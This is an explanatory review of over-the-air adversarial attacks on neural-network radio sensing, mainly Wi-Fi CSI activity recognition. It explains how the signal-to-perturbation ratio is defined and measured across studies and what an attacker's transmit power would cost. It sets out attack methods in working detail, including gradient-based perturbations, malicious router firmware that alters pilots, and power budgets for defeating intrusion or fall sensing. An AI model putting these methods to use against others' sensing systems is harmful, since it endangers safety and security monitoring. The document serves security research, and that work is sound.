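# Over-the-air adversarial attacks on radio sensing: the signal-to-perturbation budget and the gap between digital and physical attacks

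## How does radio sensing work, and what counts as attacking it?

Radio sensing is the use of radio signals to detect what people and objects are doing. Someone who walks through a room reflects and blocks part of the signal between a Wi-Fi router and a laptop, and software on the laptop can detect the walking from the change in the signal. The person doesn't need to carry a device, and the method works in the dark. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists uses that range from monitoring breathing and heartbeat in elder care to gesture control, intrusion alarms and driving. A neural network now usually interprets the signal, and neural networks have a well-documented weakness: a small, carefully computed change to the input can produce a wrong answer. Researchers who work on attacks study whether someone can cause such a change by radio, without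 touching the sensing device.

### From a packet to a label

Wi-Fi equipment measures the room as a by-product of ordinary communication. The signal occupies many narrow frequency slots called subcarriers. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives 52 for a normal 20 MHz channel. Every packet starts with a short burst that marks its arrival, followed by the pilot, or long training field, and then the data. The Wi-Fi standard fixes the pilot, so the receiver has a copy of it before any packet arrives.

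Weigel, Kiefhaber and colleagues (2026), in *WiFlow*, write what reaches the receiver as

y = Hx + n

where x is the transmitted signal, y the received one, n noise, and H the channel, meaning everything the room did to the signal on the way. On a single subcarrier between one pair of antennas, H is one complex number. Its magnitude is the factor by which the path weakened the signal, and its angle is the shift in phase, the position of the wave within its cycle. During the pilot the receiver has both x and y, so it can estimate H. The commonest method, least squares, amounts to a division in this simple case: Ĥ = y/x, which equals H plus a little noise. The set of these estimates, one per subcarrier and antenna pair, is the channel state information, or CSI. The receiver needs it to undo the room's distortion and decode the data. Sensing software takes the same numbers and treats them as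 a measurement of the room.

Movement shows up in them because H is a sum over paths. Portner, Gringoli and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Story*, give it for subcarrier k as

H_k = Σ_p α_p · exp(−j2π f_k τ_p)

with α_p the attenuation along path p, τ_p its delay and f_k the frequency of the subcarrier. Waves that arrive by different routes reinforce or cancel one another according to their delays. At 5 GHz a wavelength is 6 cm, so a reflection off someone's arm that lengthens by 3 cm goes from strengthening the direct wave to weakening it. The shift differs slightly from one subcarrier to the next, which is why dozens of them carry more information than one.

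Each packet gives only a snapshot, so sensing an activity takes many packets. Weigel's transmitter sent 1,000 a second. In one of the public data sets used in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025), a sample of someone's activity is an array of three antenna channels by 114 subcarriers by 250 time steps, or 85,500 numbers.

Raw CSI also contains a lot of variation unrelated to the room. Portner and colleagues fed the same signal to eight receivers of six types and found that most of the differences in their output came from automatic gain control, which adjusts amplification to suit the incoming signal, and from fixed distortions specific to each chip. A recognition model trained on one receiver fell to as little as 20% accuracy on another. Removing the gain and standardising the values recovered up to 75% of the lost accuracy.

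Phase is harder to use than amplitude because the transmitter's and receiver's clocks are never perfectly synchronised, and the receiver may detect the start of a packet slightly early or late. *FuseFi* (2025), a system that works with ordinary Wi-Fi traffic, uses only amplitude. *WhoFi* (2025), which identifies people, applies the standard correction. A timing error adds a phase shift that grows linearly across the subcarriers, so the software fits that line and subtracts it. Normalisation usually follows. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, for example, subtract each subcarrier's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

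The cleaned array goes into the classifier, which scores each possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. Under good conditions, Li and colleagues' classifier told six activities apart, including kicking, squatting and walking, with 96.57% accuracy.

Radar can also sense people, but it uses one device that transmits a signal and receives its own echo. In the common type that Han and colleagues describe, the radar sends a chirp, a tone whose frequency rises steadily at a rate S. An echo from distance d returns after τ = 2d/c, where c is the speed of light; for a person 3 m away, that is 20 billionths of a second. The outgoing chirp has risen by Sτ in that time, so mixing it with the echo produces a beat at frequency Sτ = 2dS/c, which gives the distance. Phase changes from chirp to chirp give speed, and phase differences between receiving antennas give angle. There is no pilot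 exchange with a second device, so an attacker has to interfere with the echo.

### Adversarial perturbations

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "evasion" to mean changing a trained model's input so that its output changes. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the adversarial perturbation. In 2013, groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently worked out how to find such perturbations using gradients. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues later reduced the procedure to one step, the fast gradient sign method.

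The step runs training in reverse. Training relies on a loss L, a number that is high when the model's answer is far from the correct one, and it adjusts the model's weights to bring L down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to push L up. Write u for the clean input (here the CSI array) and c for its correct label. The gradient ∇L then has one entry for each number in u, and that entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when the number increases. In the form that Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?*, apply to CSI, the adversarial example is

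u′ = u + ε · sign(∇L(u, c))

Every entry of u moves by the same small amount ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.

Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Random noise of the same size moves about half the entries the wrong way, so most of its effect cancels. If all n entries of the gradient were equally large, the computed step would raise the loss about √n times as much as random noise typically shifts it, or about 290 times as much for an array of 85,500 numbers. This advantage depends on the attacker setting every entry separately. Stronger methods, such as projected gradient descent, repeat the step many times and after each one bring the perturbation back within a limit on its total size. That limit is the attacker's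 budget, which radio studies usually express as the ratio of the signal's energy to the perturbation's.

Computing the gradient requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model, and commonly trains a substitute, called a surrogate, on similar data and computes the perturbation on that. This works because a perturbation made for one network often works on another, though Shahriar and colleagues note that it usually loses some effectiveness in the transfer. NIST places a range of grey-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

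An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes test untargeted attacks on activity recognition, where they reason that an attacker probably wants to disrupt the system, and targeted attacks on person identification, where an intruder wants to pass as a particular resident.

A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern meant to work on most inputs. It matters more in radio sensing than in image recognition because of timing. The gradient step needs the complete input, which an attacker with a photograph already has, but an attacker who wants to disturb the sensing of a fall has to transmit while the person is still falling. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) make this objection to using the one-step method live in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human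 Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*. They instead use a generator to predict a suitable perturbation from the last few CSI measurements. A universal perturbation also avoids the problem, because the attacker computes it beforehand.

### Where an attacker can act

The first position is inside the receiver, after it has computed the CSI and before the classifier runs. In this digital attack, the attacker edits the CSI array directly and can change each entry independently. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get in through compromised software, malicious firmware or access to stored sensing data. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the CSI stays inside a device that the attacker does not control. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use the digital attack anyway, as an upper limit on the damage a radio attack could do. They do so because a receiver's gain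 control and synchronisation have no usable gradient, so the usual methods cannot compute the worst possible radio attack. However, the limit can hold only for perturbations of equal size, and an attacker with a transmitter may use a larger perturbation than the digital experiment assumed.

The attacker's second possible position is at the sensing transmitter. Li and colleagues consider a router with malicious firmware that multiplies the pilot on each subcarrier by a factor α the attacker chooses. The receiver still divides by the original pilot, so it estimates the channel as αH instead of H. Portner and colleagues used the same manipulation harmlessly, to test receivers against a known change, and point out that the receiver cannot distinguish it from a real change in the channel. The attack needs no separate timing because the altered pilot is part of the packet.

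Third, an attacker can interfere with the signal between the transmitter and receiver by using a separate transmitter in the room. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) models the receiver's estimate under this attack as H + G·p, where p is the perturbation as the attacker sent it and G is the channel from the attacker's antenna to the receiver, including timing errors. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) identifies the lack of synchronisation and the attacker's own channel as the difficulties specific to radio. Attackers can also use objects instead of a transmitter. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks by whether they affect the source, the channel or the sensed target, and places tags that absorb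 or reflect radar waves in the last group.

Attacks from the transmitter and from the air are both over-the-air attacks, because their effect reaches the victim's receiver as radio waves. Shahriar and colleagues call them physical attacks, and Kim and colleagues call them remote attacks. A study can assume an over-the-air attacker without transmitting anything. Kim and colleagues obtained much of their evidence by calculating how an altered pilot would have changed CSI that other people had already recorded. Only their live experiment, which used software-defined radios (radios whose signals a program generates), exposed the perturbation to a real channel.

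Kim and colleagues also reverse the usual roles. Their attacker is the household's own router, and the victim is a device that tracks the residents' movements without consent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Protection in WiFi Sensing via CSI Fuzzing*, likewise alter pilots to protect privacy, arguing that Wi-Fi has no effective encryption for the part of the packet that reveals the CSI. The mathematics is the same as for a hostile attack, but some assumptions are easier to justify because a defender legitimately controls the router, can switch on the perturbation when needed, and can accept any wrong label.

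### Attack success rate

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), but not all define it the same way. Let A₀ be the classifier's accuracy without an attack and A its accuracy under attack. One common definition is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies, 1 − A. Kim and colleagues use the relative fall in accuracy, (A₀ − A)/A₀. Li and colleagues describe a misclassified sample as a success, but their formula for untargeted attacks is the absolute fall in accuracy, A₀ − A.

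Kim and colleagues' surrogate models averaged 93% accuracy, and two of their three data sets have six activities. If an attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 93% to that of random guessing among six classes (16.7%), the relative drop would be (93 − 16.7)/93, or 82%. The table compares this with the other two measures and includes a two-class system, such as a fall alarm, that starts from the same accuracy.

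| Measure | No attack | Guessing among six classes | Guessing between two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share misclassified, 1 − A | 7% | 83.3% | 50% |
| Relative fall, (A₀ − A)/A₀ | 0% | 82% | 46% |
| Absolute fall, A₀ − A | 0 points | 76.3 points | 43 points |

The first measure counts mistakes that the model would have made anyway as successes for the attacker, which matters much more for a poor classifier than for a good one. With any of the three measures, an ASR of 46% or 50% can mean that a two-class alarm has become worthless, while a six-class recogniser with the same ASR is still far better than guessing.

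The success rate of a targeted attack is the share of inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. Chance contributes much less to this rate than to the untargeted one. Without any attack, Li and colleagues' activity classifier produced a given wrong label for 0.58% of samples on average. A high targeted rate is therefore stronger evidence of control over the model than an equally high untargeted rate.

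## What does the signal-to-perturbation ratio measure?

The signal-to-perturbation ratio, or SPR, compares the energy of a clean signal with the energy of the change that an attacker makes to it. If x is the clean signal, written as a list of numbers, and δ is the perturbation, a list of the same length, then

SPR = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²)

in decibels. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so ‖x‖² is simply that sum. Engineers call it energy because the power of a radio wave grows with the square of its amplitude. At an SPR of 20 dB the signal has 100 times as much energy as the perturbation, and every further drop of 10 dB gives the attacker ten times more.

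Many studies use the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) instead. It is the inverse of the SPR, so its value in decibels has the opposite sign, and a PSR of −20 dB is an SPR of 20 dB. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes define PSR this way but state their budgets as "SNR", the usual abbreviation for the signal-to-noise ratio. Their SNR of 20 dB is an SPR of 20 dB and does not depend on receiver noise.

### From decibels to a limit

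An attack algorithm needs its limit in the units of the data. Dividing the SPR by 10 and undoing the logarithm gives ‖δ‖²/‖x‖² = 10^(−SPR/10). Taking the square root and multiplying by ‖x‖ gives the largest norm the perturbation may have:

ε = ‖x‖ · 10^(−SPR/20)

Here ε limits the norm of the whole perturbation, ‖δ‖, whereas in the fast gradient sign method it was the size of the change to each number. If a step of projected gradient descent raises the norm above ε, the algorithm multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖, which reduces the norm to ε without changing the entries' relative sizes.

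Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested four budgets:

| SPR | Perturbation energy as a share of signal energy | Perturbation norm as a share of signal norm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.01% | 1% |
| 20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| 10 dB | 10% | 32% |
| 5 dB | 32% | 56% |

The norm better indicates how different the altered signal looks. At 5 dB, the perturbation's norm is more than half the signal's, so the perturbation is hard to call small.

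A limit on the norm lets the attacker choose how to distribute the perturbation across the sample. One of the data sets in that study has 85,500 numbers per sample, standardised so that their root-mean-square value is about 1. A typical sample has a norm of about √85,500, or 292, so a budget of 20 dB allows a perturbation with a norm of about 29. The attacker can change every number by 0.1 standard deviations or a single number by 29 standard deviations.

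### Other limits on size

The fast gradient sign method caps the largest change to any single entry, which prevents an attack from concentrating the perturbation in a few large changes. Suppose the signal has an average power of 1 and the cap is 0.1. Changing every entry by 0.1 gives an SPR of 20 dB, while changing only one entry in a hundred by 0.1 gives 40 dB. The cap sets the lowest SPR an attack can have, but the actual SPR depends on how many entries the attacker changes and by how much.

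Some studies limit the perturbation's norm to the same value for every signal. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) does this in attacks on a classifier that recognises modulation, the way a radio signal encodes its data. It reports the resulting SPR using the average energy of the clean signals. A fixed limit allows a larger perturbation relative to a weaker signal, so a signal with a tenth of the energy of another has an SPR 10 dB lower.

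The perturbation-to-noise ratio compares the perturbation with the random noise already in the received signal. In decibels, it equals the signal-to-noise ratio minus the SPR. At a fixed SPR of 20 dB, if the signal is 30 dB above the noise, the perturbation is 10 dB above it. If the signal is only 10 dB above the noise, the perturbation is 10 dB below it and much harder to make out. To estimate how fast a Wi-Fi link can run under attack, Kim and colleagues divide the pilot's energy on each subcarrier by the combined energy of the perturbation and the noise. If both are 20 dB below the pilot, this ratio is 17 dB.

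### Where studies measure the ratio

In radio sensing, x could be the waveform in the air, the pilot, the CSI, or the array that the software passes to the model. The same attack can have a different SPR for each choice of x.

Take an attack at the sensing transmitter. On one subcarrier it sends x + b in place of the pilot x, and the receiver, which still divides by x, estimates

Ĥ = H(x + b)/x = H + H·b/x

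The relative change in this one CSI value is b/x, exactly as in the pilot. Over many subcarriers, the relative changes in the CSI and the pilots no longer match, because the channel H weakens some subcarriers more than others. Suppose two subcarriers have equal pilots, but the second arrives with 1% of the energy of the first. If an attacker adds a perturbation as strong as the pilot to the second subcarrier alone, the SPR is 3 dB on the pilots and 20 dB on the CSI. Measuring over the whole packet, including data that the attacker does not perturb, also raises the SPR. If the pilot makes up 5% of the packet's energy, the increase is 13 dB.

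A ratio measured on the model's input is further removed from the radio wave. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attack a system that recognises individual transmitters by tiny manufacturing flaws in their hardware. They add the perturbation to a processed spectrogram, which shows the signal's strength at each time and frequency, and calculate PSR there.

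In *Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the perturbation from one attack in both the spectrogram and the waveform. They attacked a network that uses spectrograms to detect transmissions in wideband recordings. They limited the perturbation to 2% of the spectrogram's norm, an SPR of 34 dB, and then converted the altered spectrogram back into a waveform. With projected gradient descent, the waveform differed from the original by 9.7% of its norm on average (about 20 dB) and 17.5% at most (about 15 dB). A plain Fourier transform would have preserved the ratio, but a spectrogram consists of many short, overlapping transforms, and converting it back is inexact. Even without an attack, the round trip changed the waveform by 4.7%. Some of the average gap of 14 dB is therefore conversion error, though transmitting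 the altered waveform would transmit that error too.

Filters also change the ratio, even when the attack stays the same. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues placed a low-pass filter, which removes rapid variations, in front of their classifier. It usually removed a larger share of the perturbation than of the signal. For BPSK, a simple digital modulation, it raised the SPR by about 2 dB, to 17.4 dB. But for single-sideband AM, which is used for voice radio, it removed about 90% of the signal's energy and only half of the perturbation's, so the SPR fell from about 15.7 dB to 8.9 dB.

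### What studies average

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes normally calculate the limit for each sample from that sample's own norm. A universal perturbation has to be the same for every sample, so for this they use the mean norm of the data set. The attack is then 6 dB stronger than the stated budget for a sample with half the mean norm, and 6 dB weaker for one with twice the mean norm. Yin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, also scale their universal perturbations to the average power of the samples, and give PSR as a fraction rather than in decibels.

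Kim and colleagues define PSR using amplitude rather than energy, as the average ratio of the perturbation's amplitude to the pilot's over all time steps, subcarriers and transmitting antennas. They report it in decibels without stating how they convert it. With 20 log₁₀, the usual conversion for amplitudes, their PSR of −4 dB is an amplitude ratio of 0.63. With 10 log₁₀, the ratio is 0.40. If the perturbation is equally strong everywhere, these ratios correspond to SPRs of 4 dB and 8 dB, respectively. The first conversion is more likely because it follows the convention, but the definition is consistent with both.

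An average of amplitudes also understates the energy of an uneven perturbation. If an attacker changes a quarter of the pilot values, each by as much as the pilot's own amplitude, the average amplitude ratio is 0.25, or −12 dB by the usual conversion. But the perturbation has a quarter of the pilot's energy, which is −6 dB. Kim and colleagues find that their perturbations are spread more evenly over time than those of most rival methods, so in their comparisons at the same reported PSR, the less even perturbations from rival methods probably had more energy.

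The last column of the table converts one figure from each study to SPR. The figures are then on the same scale, but they still describe different signals.

| Study | What the ratio compares | Figure as reported | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Energy of standardised CSI amplitudes | "SNR" of 20 dB | 20 dB |
| Kim and colleagues | Average amplitude of pilots | PSR of −4 dB | 4 dB, or 8 dB with 10 log₁₀ |
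| Yin and colleagues | Power of CSI amplitudes | PSR of 0.0005 | 33 dB |
| Ma and colleagues | Power of a processed spectrogram | PSR of −30 dB | 30 dB |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Norm of a spectrogram | 2% | 34 dB |

### The part of the signal that never moves

The choice of signal matters most in sensing because much of the CSI often doesn't depend on the person. The direct path from transmitter to receiver and the reflections off walls and furniture stay the same while the person moves, and they can be far stronger than the reflection off the person's body.

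Suppose, as an illustration, that a moving person contributes 1% of the energy in a CSI recording and the static paths contribute the other 99%. A perturbation at 20 dB SPR also has 1% of the recording's energy, so it carries as much energy as the motion the model is meant to read. Now let the software subtract the static part before anyone calculates the ratio. The clean signal shrinks to the motion alone, the perturbation stays as it was, and the same attack has an SPR of 0 dB. In general, if the motion accounts for a share q of the energy, then

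SPR relative to the motion = SPR + 10 log₁₀ q

For q = 1%, this lowers every budget by 20 dB. An attack at 40 dB still has much less energy than the motion, while an attack at 10 dB has ten times as much. The calculation assumes that the perturbation varies over time. If the attacker added a constant, subtracting each recording's average would remove it along with the reflections from the walls.

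Counting the constant part of the signal can change which of two published budgets is tighter. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes subtract each subcarrier's mean before they measure the ratio, which removes most of the constant part. Yin and colleagues measure it on CSI amplitudes, and the example they plot stays well above zero, so a large constant part remains. An amplitude with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has only 2% of its energy in the variation. If that were typical, the 33 dB budget in Yin and colleagues' study would be about 16 dB relative to the variation. It would then be about 4 dB looser than a 20 dB budget on standardised data, although it looks 13 dB tighter.

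### Size, shape and the random-noise control

The ratio limits the size of a perturbation but not its shape. Yin and colleagues show how much shape matters with two attacks on the same gesture recogniser at the same SPR, 32 dB. Both attacks were meant to make the model classify the person's gesture as drawing an O in the air. The one-step gradient method succeeded 21% of the time, and projected gradient descent succeeded 79% of the time.

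Random noise has no useful shape, so it would have to be larger to make up for the gradient step's 290-fold advantage on an array of 85,500 numbers. Its SPR would need to be about 49 dB lower. This estimate holds only for small perturbations and a model that responds smoothly, but it gives an idea of how much a carefully computed shape could help.

A study of these attacks therefore needs a control with random noise at the same SPR, measured at the same point and given to the same model. Without it, a fall in accuracy could mean either that the attacker found a weakness in the model or that the perturbation was simply large enough to drown out the signal, as ordinary jamming does.

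Yin and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise of the same power in a white-box test on a data set of 276 sign-language gestures. At 33 dB SPR, the one-step method misled the model on 61.4% of samples, projected gradient descent on up to 89.5%, and DeepFool, which looks for the shortest way across the boundary between two labels, on 91.2%. The Gaussian noise did no harm, so the damage at that budget came from the perturbation's shape.

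The result was less clear-cut in their hardest black-box test, where the attacker didn't know which gestures the victim's model recognised. The researchers sorted CSI from another receiver into clusters, trained a surrogate model on the clusters and used it to compute a universal perturbation. They tried budgets as loose as 15 dB on a data set of six gestures. The universal perturbations had an average success rate of 80%, close to the 83% error rate expected from random guessing among six gestures. Noise alone reached 40%, so the crafted shape made a large difference, but a smaller one than the 80% alone would suggest.

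Two of the studies outside human sensing found a clearer difference between the effects of adversarial perturbations and random noise. In Ma and colleagues' white-box test at 30 dB, projected gradient descent cut device identification accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, while white noise of equal power had hardly any effect. Li, Wang and colleagues scored their detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed transmissions and false alarms. The detector scored 0.815 on clean recordings, 0.534 under an attack with 2% of the spectrogram's norm, and 0.816 under random noise with 10% of the norm, which is 25 times the attack's energy.

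White noise is a fairly weak control, however, because sensing software often smooths its input, which removes much of the noise and may remove less of a slowly varying perturbation. A stricter control would keep the perturbation's mix of frequencies and disrupt only its fit to the signal. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test by adding a universal perturbation without aligning it with the packet. It misled the classifiers less often than the same perturbation did with approximate alignment.

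Gopalakrishnan and Hailes don't report a control using noise of equal power at any of their four budgets. Kim and colleagues compare their method with five other attacks, but not with random noise. This omission matters more at Kim and colleagues' budgets, around 4 dB on the usual reading, than it would at 33 dB, because a perturbation with 40% of the pilot's energy might well confuse an activity classifier whatever its shape. Their results are enough to rank the attacks, but not to show how much of the lost accuracy is due to each attack's design.

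## What does the ratio cost an attacker, and what does it fail to limit?

An attacker who transmits from across the room has to work out what transmit power will produce the intended SPR at the victim's receiver. Engineers give power in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt, so 20 dBm is 100 mW. In free space, with no walls or reflections, received power falls with the square of the distance, or by 6 dB each time the distance doubles.

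Suppose the legitimate transmitter is 4 m from the receiver and sends at 20 dBm, while the attacker is 8 m from the receiver and has an equal antenna. If both sent at 20 dBm, the attacker's signal would arrive 6 dB weaker. An SPR of 10 dB requires it to arrive 10 dB weaker, so the attacker turns the power down by the other 4 dB, to 16 dBm, or 40 mW. In general, if the transmitter is at distance d_t and the attacker at d_a,

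P_a = P_t − SPR + 20 log₁₀(d_a/d_t)

The table applies this to the four budgets that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested.

| SPR at the receiver | Attacker at 8 m | Attacker at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | −14 dBm (0.04 mW) | 0 dBm (1 mW) |
| 20 dB | 6 dBm (4 mW) | 20 dBm (100 mW) |
| 10 dB | 16 dBm (40 mW) | 30 dBm (1 W) |
| 5 dB | 21 dBm (126 mW) | 35 dBm (3.2 W) |

These powers are based on a ratio between radio waves, whereas Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measured their ratio on CSI after subtracting the mean. If only 2% of the energy remains after that subtraction, 10 dB on their scale is about 27 dB on the full signal, and the attacker at 8 m needs roughly 0.8 mW.

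In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) sent signals between two software-defined radios 4 to 16 feet apart. The received signal weakened by 11.8 dB over that range, close to the 12 dB that the distance term gives for two doublings of distance in free space.

A crafted perturbation can do the same damage as noise with less power. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, attacked a modulation classifier. At an SPR of 10 dB, the fast gradient sign method pushed its accuracy below random guessing, and Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger to do the same. The attacker at 8 m would need 40 mW for the perturbation and 250 mW for the noise. However, Flowers and colleagues added the perturbation and the noise directly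 to the classifier's input, so the 8 dB saving doesn't account for anything the perturbation loses in transmission.

An attacker at the sensing transmitter can skip this calculation because the signal and the perturbation take the same path and weaken by the same factor. The calculation also doesn't apply to reflectors, because they add no power of their own.

### Walls, antennas and fading

A wall between the attacker and the receiver adds its loss to the power the attacker needs. If it blocks 10 dB, the 16 dBm in the example becomes 26 dBm, or 400 mW. If the wall blocks only the legitimate signal, the attacker needs just 6 dBm, or 4 mW. An attacker in the same room as the receiver may therefore need very little power if the router is next door.

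Antenna direction works the same way. An antenna that sends 10 dB more power towards the receiver lets the attacker transmit with 10 dB less. Flowers and colleagues point out that an attacker could also aim the perturbation at the classifier and spare other receivers. The SPR at the victim then does not measure how much the attack disturbs other receivers.

Fading makes the ratio vary over time and between subcarriers, as reflections reinforce or cancel one another. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) models the attacker's channel with path loss, shadowing by obstacles and Rayleigh fading, the usual model for many reflected paths with no dominant one. Under Rayleigh fading, received power is more than 10 dB below its average about 10% of the time. If the attacker's link fades like this and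 the legitimate link stays steady, an attacker who wants an SPR of 10 dB or lower 90% of the time needs about 400 mW instead of 40 mW. A digital experiment that gives every sample the same SPR leaves out this variation.

### What the budget stands for

In image recognition, a small norm is used as a proxy for a change that people can't see. People don't normally look at radio signals, so a limit on the SPR needs another justification. Possible reasons are to keep the perturbation below the noise, keep packets decodable, meet spectrum rules or avoid detectors. These are sensible aims for an attacker, but limiting the ratio doesn't by itself guarantee any of them.

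In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) proposed the nearest equivalent to invisibility. They call a perturbation imperceptible, or nearly so, if it has no more power than the noise. This requires an SPR at least as high as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), so the higher the SNR, the weaker the perturbation must be relative to the signal. In the free-space example at 5 GHz, the legitimate signal loses about 58 dB over 4 m and arrives at −38 dBm. Thermal noise in a 20 MHz channel is about −101 dBm, or −94 dBm if the receiver's electronics add 7 dB, which gives an SNR of about 56 dB. A perturbation would therefore be about 46 dB above the noise at 10 dB SPR, and about 16 dB above it at 40 dB SPR.

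Keeping a perturbation below the noise doesn't hide it if it repeats. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) simulated a defender who sends known pilots, subtracts them from the received signal and averages 10,000 of the differences. Averaging that many lowers the power of independent noise by 40 dB, so a fixed perturbation 20 dB below the noise would end up 20 dB above it, provided it arrived with the same phase each time. In the simulations, subtracting this estimate of the perturbation completely removed the effect of a single universal perturbation.

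Whether a packet remains decodable depends on its modulation as well as the SPR. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) studied a transmitter that perturbs its own signal to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. They limit the perturbation to protect decoding and say that visual similarity doesn't matter. Yet in their simulations at an SPR of about 11.5 dB, 64-QAM had many bit errors, while BPSK and QPSK had none.

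The spacing of the symbols explains the difference. A receiver decodes a symbol by choosing the nearest point the modulation allows. BPSK has two points and QPSK four, while 64-QAM fits 64 into the same average energy. If that energy is 1, a BPSK symbol can move by 1 before it reaches the boundary with its neighbour, but a 64-QAM symbol can move by only 0.15. A perturbation at 11.5 dB has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.27, which is between the two. At 4 dB, Flowers and colleagues similarly found that BPSK had no noticeable extra errors when the SNR was above 15 dB, while 16-QAM had a bit error rate of about 16% even without noise.

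Spectrum rules normally limit absolute power and emissions outside the assigned channel, but a ratio to someone else's signal limits neither. With a legal limit of 20 dBm, for instance, the attacker at 8 m could reach an SPR of 10 dB, but the attacker at 40 m could not. The perturbation may also spread outside the channel. *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* (DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley, 2020) describes a network that alters a transmission to fool an eavesdropper. Its training included an energy penalty based on the PSR, but when the training also had to balance evasion and bit errors, some of the perturbation still fell outside the signal's main band.

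One experiment replaced the energy penalty with one that compares the spectra of the perturbation and the signal. A version of this penalty kept more of the perturbation in the band but caused more bit errors than another version, which put more energy outside the band. The spectra were judged mainly by eye and weren't tested against a regulatory limit. The experiment therefore shows that the ratio doesn't limit the perturbation's spectrum, but not that the new penalty would satisfy a regulator.

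To test detection, Bahramali and colleagues held the SPR at 6 dB and changed the perturbation's statistics. They trained a network to tell perturbations from Gaussian noise and scored it by F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms. Guessing would score 0.5 in this test. The detector scored 0.99 on ordinary perturbations. When the attacker's training also rewarded perturbations that resembled Gaussian noise, the score fell to 0.61, and the attack did slightly less damage to the victim. A stronger reward lowered the score to 0.53 but weakened the attack more. The detector couldn't rely on the perturbations' strength, because the researchers matched the noise to their average mean and standard deviation. A receiver that tracks its normal noise level might still notice a perturbation at 6 dB.

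### Measuring harm to communication

Sadeghi and Larsson reported only power ratios and classifier accuracy, and added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. In 2019, researchers began to measure bit error rate, the share of bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly. Their attacker was usually a transmitter that had to make an eavesdropper misidentify its modulation while keeping the message readable to a friendly receiver.

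Flowers and colleagues expressed the harm as extra transmitter power. At an SNR of 10 dB, a BPSK transmitter that perturbed its signal at 8 dB SPR needed about 2 dB more power, or 58% more, to keep its original bit error rate. An eavesdropper with an SNR of 10 dB still classified 20% of the signals correctly. At 4 dB SPR, the attack also fooled eavesdroppers with noisier reception, but the transmitter needed about 4 dB more power, which is 2.5 times the original power.

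Hameed and colleagues went further and made the bit error rate part of the attack's objective. Small changes to a signal usually leave every decoded bit the same, so the error rate has no usable gradient. They estimated one by changing the signal slightly in random opposite directions and comparing the error rates. One version of their attack balanced evasion against errors, and another took only steps that should leave the error rate unchanged. At an SNR of 12 dB or more, both fooled the eavesdropper about as well as an attack that ignored errors, and the receiver made significantly fewer mistakes. With enough weight on decoding, a perturbation of 64-QAM caused no more errors than random noise of the same energy but was far better at misleading the classifier. The SPR was the same throughout, so it could not reflect the improvement.

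Errors in 64-QAM were still well above normal, but error-correcting codes could reduce them. These codes add redundant bits that the receiver uses to repair mistakes. Hameed and colleagues first used a code rate of 2/3, meaning two data bits for every three sent. At a rate of 1/2, one of their attacks on 64-QAM caused no errors when the SNR was at least 16 dB, but the transmitter sends a quarter less data in the same time at this rate.

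DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, trained a neural network to perturb signals already encoded with a Hamming code, which turns four data bits into seven and can correct one error in each group. With QPSK, this network reached a bit error rate of one in a thousand at an SNR 1.5 to 2 dB lower than a network trained without the code. Some of this gain may come from the code itself. When both networks perturbed coded signals, training with the code still improved communication by roughly 25%, but the eavesdropper also classified the signals slightly better. The network had no description of the code, so it learned from the decoding errors which changes the code could repair.

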